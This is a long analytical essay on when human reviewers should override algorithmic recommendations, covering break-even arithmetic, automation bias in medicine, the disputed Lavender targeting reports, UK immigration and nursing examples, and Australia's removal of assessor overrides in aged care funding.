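Some simple arithmetic shows when overrides of either kind, the judges' or the screeners', reduce errors. Take a decision with only two options, such as releasing or detaining a defendant, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one always creates an error. As before, a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, and people override a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the right ones. If nobody overrides anything, the error rate is *e*. With override it becomes:

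error rate = *e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

This is lower than *e* only if people correct more errors than they make:

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose reviewers override 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and only 2 per cent of right ones. In 1,000 cases, the result depends on how good the system is:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors without override | Errors corrected | Errors made | Errors with override |
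|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4 | about 20 | about 21 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but they stop helping when the system's error rate falls below *f* ÷ (*h* + *f*), or about 4.8 per cent. Emanuel made the same point to Southwick with the example of an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Reviewers who caught 40 per cent of its errors would improve on it only if they overrode no more than about one in 2,500 of its correct recommendations.

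Overrides improve decisions overall only if more than half of them are right. In the Harvard-linked practices described earlier, reviewers judged 68 per cent of a sample of drug-alert overrides appropriate, which meets this condition. The doctors in the 461 visits did not meet it, if every recommendation that was not optimal counts as wrong. About 23 per cent of the AI's recommendations fell short of optimal, so the doctors had plenty to correct. They would have improved decisions overall if they had been more than 3.4 times as likely to improve a suboptimal recommendation as to spoil an optimal one, but they were not.

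The rule treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the reviewers correct four errors and make about 20. Their review would still be worthwhile if each error they corrected would have done more than five times as much harm as each one they made. The same argument can be made for the Spanish rule that lets police raise a woman's risk level but not lower it.

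*h* and *f* can also change. Professionals who lose their skills will probably catch fewer errors, and the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to spot. But a reviewer can also choose where to intervene. The system might be right for 99 per cent of patients and wrong for most of those who have fallen twice since their records were last updated. If a doctor overrides it only when she knows of something like those falls, *e* is much higher in the cases where she intervenes than it is on average. This may be how the best judges beat the algorithm, and it is a good reason to allow override even when the system is better than the doctor overall.

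### Faults that hit many cases at once

An average error rate can also hide a short period with many errors. A faulty software update can affect every hospital that installs it, while one doctor's misconception affects only her own patients. Supporters of override can argue that human reviewers protect against such faults, as the Allegheny screeners partly did.

How well override protects against system faults depends on how common the faults are. Suppose the system is normally wrong in 1 per cent of cases and a fault raises this to 30 per cent. With the same reviewers as before, override prevents a net 106 errors per 1,000 cases during the fault and adds about 16 per 1,000 the rest of the time. Override would therefore reduce total errors only if the fault affected more than about 13 per cent of all cases. Few hospitals would keep software that failed that often, so rare faults alone do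 not justify frequent overriding unless the errors they cause are unusually harmful.

Reviewers could do far more good if they noticed the pattern and had someone switch the system off. The Allegheny workers compensated for wrong scores one case at a time, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault itself if the tool had shown the data it was using. An engineer could have found the zeros by comparing the live data with the county's records, without deciding any cases. The risk of shared faults is therefore mainly a reason for regular monitoring and the power to stop the system. It is also a reason to keep people who can do the work without the system. Emanuel agrees on this point, and told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline.

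### What patients value

The calculations so far all assume that each case has a right answer. For the man with the irregular heartbeat, the answer depends partly on whether he is more afraid of a stroke or of a serious bleed. If he would rather risk the stroke and his doctor withholds the blood thinner, a study that scores doctors against the guideline will count her decision as an error.

In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They say choosing a treatment is different because someone has to decide which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines rest on trials whose participants may have had fewer illnesses or different goals than that patient,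 so "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine".

Research on this decision gives reason to doubt the "often". Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of patients with atrial fibrillation, a common form of irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors chose no better than at random. The objection is serious but incomplete, because two patients who would respond identically to a drug may still feel differently about the risk of bleeding. A doctor can defend her departure on that ground if she asked the patient and he told her how he felt. If she only guessed, she may be making the same mistake as the weaker judges, who relied on factors that predicted little.

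AI could ask the patient too, and the AMIE results suggest it might do so well. But designers can't anticipate everything that matters to people. A patient may want to avoid a drug because his brother bled to death while taking it, or because he works alone on a farm two hours from a hospital. If the software can't take such a reason into account, the reason can affect the decision only if someone is able to depart from the software's recommendation.

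This argument depends on what the law allows a decision-maker to consider. Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so they could not excuse a poor prediction by appealing to other values. Workers in Allegheny County had to consider recent investigations and the county's resources as well as risk, so they could reasonably decline to investigate a family with a correctly calculated high score.

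The difference changes the result of applying the break-even rule to them. They overrode about 34 per cent of all flagged cases and 43 per cent of those flagged by mistake. If every correctly flagged case had needed an investigation, their overrides would have reduced errors only if more than about 40 per cent of the flags were mistaken. But some overrides of correct flags were presumably good decisions, and comparing scores cannot show how many.

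### Someone who answers for the decision

Parsons and Rodman's main claim is that the doctor's lasting role is accountability, which they define as owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the result. They argue that a doctor who expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that she truly owns that risk only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome, so signing whatever the software recommends would not be enough.

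Public scrutiny can make judges follow algorithmic recommendations more often without improving results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards they returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. Elections are a crude form of accountability, though, and a doctor who has to face her patient may respond differently.

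A recommendation can also weaken accountability by giving the decision-maker an excuse. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. She argues that judges have less to fear from a bad outcome if they followed the algorithm. The greater risk they may face if they override it could deter them from doing so, even when they know something important.

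Doctors may face the opposite problem. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair to make a doctor the human in the loop when the AI has been right the last 20 times, then goes wrong, and the patient sues the doctor.

Patients need someone who can explain a decision, correct it and compensate them for harm, but that need not be the treating doctor. A hospital or supplier could accept liability for an AI that acted alone, much as a manufacturer does for a faulty pacemaker. Physicians Practice notes that the law has not yet settled how a practice, its doctors and its suppliers would share liability. If a hospital wants the doctor to be liable, she needs enough time and information to disagree with the software, and permission to overrule it.

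## Why do people stop using the power to override?

Doctors may stop overruling software because it has earned their trust, which could explain why radiologists rejected fewer flagged blood clots over the years. But Medical Economics describes a tendency called algorithm aversion, in which people distrust algorithmic advice and override it even after hearing that it is more accurate. Roughly 75 per cent of studies on the topic have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. A good track record is only one possible reason a profession might overcome this aversion and accept 95 per cent of a system's recommendations.

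### Automation bias

Doctors may follow bad advice from a language model even after a course on its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

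Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which everyone had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the leading diagnosis was right almost 29 points less often in those cases. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

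Automation bias may not explain all of that gap. Every doctor could see AI advice of some kind, and the sound advice presumably helped, so a doctor who ignored ChatGPT altogether might also have scored below colleagues who had good recommendations.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

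| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20 per cent of the wrong suggestions and rejected about 20 per cent of the right ones. On these figures, accepting all 40 suggestions would have given them 28 correct ratings instead of about 25. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as someone who accepted everything. Deferring can therefore be sensible for people who cannot tell good advice from bad, but they are not much use as a safeguard.

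The system was simulated, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in daily use. The system's error rate of 30 per cent is far higher than most hospitals would tolerate. Like the trial in Pakistan, the experiment compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham made that last comparison with a commercial tool, in a study published in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a tool that marks suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without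 the tool to 39 per cent with it. This is stronger evidence of harm because the same readers had done better alone.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the missed cancers, fixating on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Those differences look too small to explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have seen a suspicious area and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it.

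The readers did not always follow the tool, however. Of the normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly dismissed 39 per cent with its help, compared with 21 per cent without it. They seem to have trusted the absence of a mark more than its presence. That habit would be dangerous in screening, where most scans are normal and nobody has a reason to look again at a cancer the tool left unmarked. But the study had only ten readers, and two-thirds of the cases were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening.

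Experiments also support the point Sterz and colleagues made about the order of events. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, including doctors, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. Doctors deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Explanations don't reliably help people catch errors. In an experiment covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9 per cent, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

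People may not notice AI's influence on their judgment. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) review automation complacency in medicine and describe a 2023 experiment in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were linked to its misleading effect. All the clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them, and doctors who believe they are still checking the AI's advice have little reason to check it more carefully.

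### Time pressure

The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case, so automation bias can occur even when reviewers are not rushed. Time pressure probably makes it worse. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues expect the usual time pressures on clinicians to compound such errors. Janhonen and colleagues list workload and time pressure among the factors that worsen complacency.

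An extreme account of rushed checking comes from the war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that early in the war the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining its reasons or the raw intelligence. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person was male, even though the officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

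A check of that kind can catch only the mistake of marking a woman. A man with no connection to either group would pass it. The officer who described the 20-second checks did dozens a day and said, in the Guardian text carried by Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, that their only contribution was a stamp of approval. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, recalled that officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake but at some point came to rely on it.

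The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In October 2026, after Abraham and Rachel Szor released the documentary *NAZA*, the army said that AI had never independently selected targets, and that the people interviewed usually knew only the initial intelligence stages, not the longer process of planning and approving strikes, according to *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026).

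The dispute is hard to settle from outside the army, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. But Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two versions at least partly consistent. The army describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Analysts may not carry out an independent examination even when a directive demands it.

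The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* adds that, by Abraham's own reporting, a strike still depended on a collateral damage review after the human check. This was a further safeguard, but estimating how many bystanders a strike will kill does not show whether the intended target is a fighter.

If the officers' account is accurate, they may not have been short of time. Fifty 20-second checks take under 17 minutes, so they could have spent longer on each unless other work filled the day. The pressure may have come from the number of targets their superiors wanted. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary that accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister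 Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

Those figures cover buildings as well as people and do not show how carefully anyone approved a particular strike, but they do suggest why a slow reviewer would have been unwelcome. A commander who wants thousands of targets decides, in effect, how long each check can last. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made a related point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, where he called the ways armies use such systems "human decisions".

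### Unequal effort

Even a reviewer with enough time may find that disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. The UK Home Office, which handles immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what caseworkers should do about particular migrants. The Guardian reported in 2024, from documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but need not explain why they accept one. The Home Office said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation.

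Suppose a caseworker has 40 cases a day and must spend ten minutes explaining each recommendation she rejects. If she rejects four, she loses 40 minutes that a colleague who accepts everything can spend on other cases. She will probably still reject a recommendation that is plainly wrong, but the extra work is most likely to sway her when a recommendation is doubtful. This example is only an illustration, and the reported rule does not by itself show that caseworkers reject too few recommendations.

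There is a good case for asking officials to give reasons, since an unexplained override may be careless or prejudiced, but so may an unexplained acceptance. When only those who disagree have to explain themselves in writing, managers also have a record of disagreements to examine but no similar record of why others agreed.

Unlike the immigration tool, drug alerts take more effort to follow than to override, because following one means changing the order. Doctors override most of them. Many alerts are irrelevant, so effort cannot be the whole explanation, but the contrast with the immigration tool is what we would expect if people tend to take the easier course.

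Employers can also make overriding a system take more effort than accepting its output, without requiring a form, by buying a system whose output is hard to check. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output gets harder to verify. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of hospital discharge software that might send a patient who cannot walk on level ground home for physiotherapy, without taking into account that he lives up several flights of stairs. The clinician can accept the plan at once, but to find the error she has to ask about his home, and the software may not show her that it left the stairs out. Janhonen and colleagues argue that a system replaces the clinician's decision rather than supporting it if nobody could assess the reasons for its recommendation in a reasonable clinical time.

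### Fear of blame

The EDPS and Albright both suggest that professionals may also avoid overriding because they fear blame. Research in which members of the public act as jurors in an invented malpractice case suggests that doctors have some reason for this fear.

Doctors who override an AI system may be judged more harshly if the patient is harmed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give standard or non-standard care. The patient was harmed in every story. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no comparable protection.

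In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist was not clearly better protected than one who had worked without AI.

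In both experiments, jurors punished the doctor who disagreed with an AI whose advice was conventional or correct. That is not unreasonable, since a doctor who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that a colleague without AI never had. But she must decide before anyone knows whether the AI is right. If she overrides it and saves the patient, there is usually no injury and no lawsuit, so juries mainly see the overrides that went badly.

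Reading a short story is also very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, and the studies did not measure how doctors respond. A doctor could equally worry about following a system that turns out to be wrong, as in the example Michelle Mello put to Wachter. But a doctor who thinks a jury will treat the software's advice as the sensible course may follow it even when she disagrees after examining the patient.

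### Pressure from the employer

For nurses, discipline by their employer is a more immediate worry than a jury. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes how Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that her patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was mistaken, but hospital rules let her override it only with a doctor's approval, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood, which carried some risk of infection for him, and the alert turned out to be false.

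Beebe was also a union representative, and one case cannot show how often this happens. National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, surveyed nurses the same year. Some said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Only a minority of those nurses said they could override it on their own. Others said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, or could not override it at all. The union campaigns against many hospital uses of AI, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Still, the replies describe rules that a hospital could easily confirm or deny.

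A hospital can defend such a rule. Sepsis can kill within hours, and an unnecessary blood test usually does far less harm than a missed infection. If nurses dismissed alerts freely, some patients might die. That is a reason to make the blood test the default, but it does not require the hospital to threaten a nurse who gives a good clinical reason for departing from it. A nurse under that threat may learn not to look for such reasons. Employers can apply similar pressure without mentioning discipline, for example when an insurer gives its staff targets for staying close to an algorithm's prediction.

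### What training can reach

Automation bias is at least partly psychological, since it appeared in experiments where nobody risked a job or a lawsuit. Training might reduce it, but flawed advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan even though all of them had been trained. The trial did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Experience seemed to help the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

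The employer decides how many cases a person must review, whether rejecting a recommendation requires extra paperwork, whose permission an override needs and what happens to someone who gets it wrong. Fear of blame comes partly from the courts, but an employer can add to it or support staff who had good reasons. Training does not change these working conditions, but improving them may also help with automation bias. Janhonen and colleagues suggest that employers can limit complacency by improving working conditions and reducing mental load, without trying to cure people of an innate bias.

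A tired reviewer who trusts the system too much and a frightened one who doesn't trust it at all may both accept every recommendation, so the two are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask staff to privately reassess a sample of cases they have already decided, with no paperwork and no consequences. If they still agree with the wrong recommendations, they may need training or better information. If they now reject many of them, they could already see the errors, and a course on automation bias would not remove the good reasons the hospital gives Beebe and her colleagues not to correct them.

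## What happened when Australia removed the override in aged care?

Melissa Beebe could override her sepsis alert if a doctor agreed. In Australia, an algorithm sets the funding level for older people's home care, and since 1 November 2025 the law has given neither the assessor who speaks to the older person nor the "assessment delegate", who formally makes the decision, a way to replace that level, even if both think it clinically wrong.

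### How answers become a funding level

The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that assessors complete during a visit or by phone. They ask about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and can add any of 11 clinically validated tests, such as tests of memory. The assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. The assessor then runs the algorithm, which places the person at one of eight levels of Support at Home (the main programme of ongoing home care), refers her to a separate home support programme, or finds her ineligible for either. A separate algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits.

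The funding algorithm follows rules and is not machine learning. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, published by Australia's national audit office, calls it "rules-based". Internal papers released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), explain what it considers:

- what the person can do for herself
- how well her needs are already being met
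- "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than others with similar abilities and support.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out how abilities and met needs count, but omit the regression equations that estimate how much each compounding factor adds. The equations were fitted to data, but the algorithm does not change with new cases, and two people with the same answers get the same level.

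The algorithm imitates the estimates of experts who, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, read people's answers and judged how much support each would need. No study has yet tested how well its results predict what care people later use or how they fare.

Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose a woman manages at home because her husband lifts her out of bed, and he is about to have heart surgery. If no question covers the surgery, the assessor can record it only in the notes. The notes may influence the support plan that the assessor later writes with the woman, but they cannot affect the plan's funding.

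### From an optional recommendation to a binding one

Assessors could override the tool in its early trials. In 2022 they tested it on actors playing older people, and an official told a Senate inquiry that they could override it then, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. A three-month trial with real clients began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

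The department asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system on. Taylor Fry assumed that the system would at first run alongside human funding decisions, and said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. It said that whether the tool could replace a human decision-maker was outside the review's scope. The data on incontinence and depression were also limited. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or about 660 people, took each test, probably because few met the criteria.

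Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department promised assessors an override in early guidance. It is less clear when the government decided to withdraw it. The Medical Republic dates the decision to the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. But in the exchange it quotes, Greg Pugh, a senior official, linked the budget to the decision to use an algorithm, and said only that "government" had removed the override.

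The released papers cover the last weeks before the change. According to a summary dated 14 October 2025, delegates must follow the criteria in the rules when they set a level. Five days later, officials were still exchanging example scenarios for the guidance, and one of them thought draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of that exchange.

On 31 October, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department prepared to send assessment staff a revised manual. It said the manual would "clarify" when they could override the tool. They could still override it to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. They could not change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. In its talking points, the department said this was because section 81-10 of the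 rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow a different level.

The override button stayed on the screen because assessors still needed it for those other recommendations. Anyone who pressed it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and to raise any use outside the guidance with the organisations that employ assessors, as part of managing their contracts. It promised to start with a "supportive and educational approach". But an assessor who pressed the button to correct a funding level would have been breaking the rules, and the department would probably have told her employer.

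At the Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, another official, answered that delegates check whether the assessor has used the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately.

Checking the answers matters because a wrong answer can produce a wrong level. But if every answer is accurate and the level is still too low, nobody in the assessment can correct it. The algorithm therefore decides the funding level, although a person signs the decision. Assessors can still influence the level through the answers they choose, as Spanish police do with VioGén. An assessor who thinks a level is too low might be tempted to describe a borderline difficulty as a severe one. The department would then have inaccurate records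 and no count of how often its staff disagreed with the algorithm. Its officials could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged a result.

### Why the government wanted a fixed result

Pugh told the inquiry that the old system had not worked. Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar needs received very different support, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent. Clients had also built up $4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

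The variation between jurisdictions is good evidence for his case. Some of it may reflect older or sicker populations, but a gap that large probably also reflects different habits among assessors. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave funds unused when they cannot find anyone to provide care.

The department also says funding is limited, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). If sympathetic assessors raised many clients by a level, the government would have to spend more or make others wait longer. The break-even rule for overrides leaves out this effect because it covers only whether the decision about each client is right. But a limited budget doesn't require a complete ban on overrides. The government could have let assessors change a small share of levels, or required a second clinician to agree to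 each change.

Consistency is valuable in itself, since people don't want their care to depend on which assessor they get. But a consistent algorithm can still assign the wrong funding level, and it then repeats the mistake for everyone with the same answers. Open Forum warns that the algorithm may systematically set funding lower than experts would and underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs.

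Open Forum adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors in separate tests can also partly cancel out, so the size of this problem is unknown. The department could measure it by having clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result.

### Complaints and reviews

In the Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the petitioner describes a partner with a brain tumour who relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level three of four under the old system, and after a reassessment the algorithm chose level three of eight. The petitioner calls this a fraction of the earlier support and says the physiotherapy will have to stop.

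Other complaints concern waiting times. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) mentions a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had treated as acceptable. According to Liao, the tool also repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. The disease can destroy a person's strength within months, so answers that are accurate on the day of the assessment may soon be badly out of date.

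The algorithm did not cause every death in the queue. The petition cites a finding by *Four Corners*, an Australian television programme, that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had already said they needed, but that year ended before the tool's results became binding. ANAO adds that about 113,150 people were still waiting to be assessed in October 2025. An override would not add money or staff, but it could move someone who was deteriorating quickly closer to the front of the queue.

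Older people can ask the department to reconsider a level within 28 days of receiving the decision. Liao reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
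| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

At the earlier Senate hearing, officials reported that only 24 of the first 181 completed reviews, about 13 per cent, had led to a different decision. By June, about 22 per cent of all completed requests had done so. The department changed the decision in 59 per cent of the 224 cases where it either confirmed or changed it.

This high rate is weak evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if they kept up that pace, fewer than one person in a hundred requested a review. Some of the rest were probably satisfied, but others may have been too ill to ask or may not have known that a higher level was possible.

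The published figures do not include the reasons for the changes either. Since the rules tie each level to a set of answers, reviewers may mostly have corrected mistakes in them. Such a review would not help someone whose answers were right but whose level was still too low.

### A bill, a detour and two reports

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry in April 2026. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry limited to complaints could miss the main issue, the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) reports that the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation and called human oversight essential.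 Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could have a new assessment if they believed the algorithm had made a mistake.

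The government preferred narrower changes. Sam Rae, the minister responsible, said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". On 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, and later that month HelloCare reported new rules for correcting errors in assessments. The government then added an escalation route for complex cases where the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can use this route to change the information that goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding level.

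The Older Persons Advocacy Network called this "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail on appeals. The route should help when an assessor has missed something the questionnaire covers, but it does nothing for needs the questionnaire leaves out, where a human assessor has the most to add.

According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has passed a bill to restore the override and the government is blocking it in the lower house. A campaign petition is a weak source, but a Senate committee was still asking for a change in the law in late November, which fits the petition's account.

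The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation process.

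The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often people received a wrong one. The report therefore supports criticism of how the department ran the system, but not the claim that the algorithm makes worse decisions than assessors did. The department cited the 22,000 trials of the questions and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports an admission at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. These statements can all be true if the trials tested the questions but not the funding decisions that the final algorithm makes from the answers.

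In November, a Senate committee's interim report also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm and that the government review what older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports a stronger finding than the Ombudsman's, that flawed scoring causes severe delays and pushes people into hospitals or residential homes too early. It also notes that an override would not fix the scoring. Assessors would have to notice and correct the same mistake repeatedly, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did.

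The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the algorithms that set funding and priority, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027. That review could answer the clinical question if it compares the algorithms' results with independent assessments of the same people.

### What Robodebt had already taught

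Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt, an automated scheme that demanded money back from people on welfare. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 a fortnight while claiming. The scheme could then bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. Robodebt was unlawful, and a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023.

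The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. An aged care assessor gathers current facts from the person, while Robodebt assumed facts that were often false. The ban on overrides is also written into law. The schemes are most alike in how hard it was for the people affected to find out how the computer reached its result.

The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations about this problem. The first was that people subject to automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and that agencies should publish their algorithms and the business rules behind them. The second was to create a dedicated body to monitor and audit such decisions. Older people could already ask for a review, so the department's failure on the first recommendation seems to be mainly that it explained and published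 too little. The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately show how a person's answers lead to a result, and warned that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

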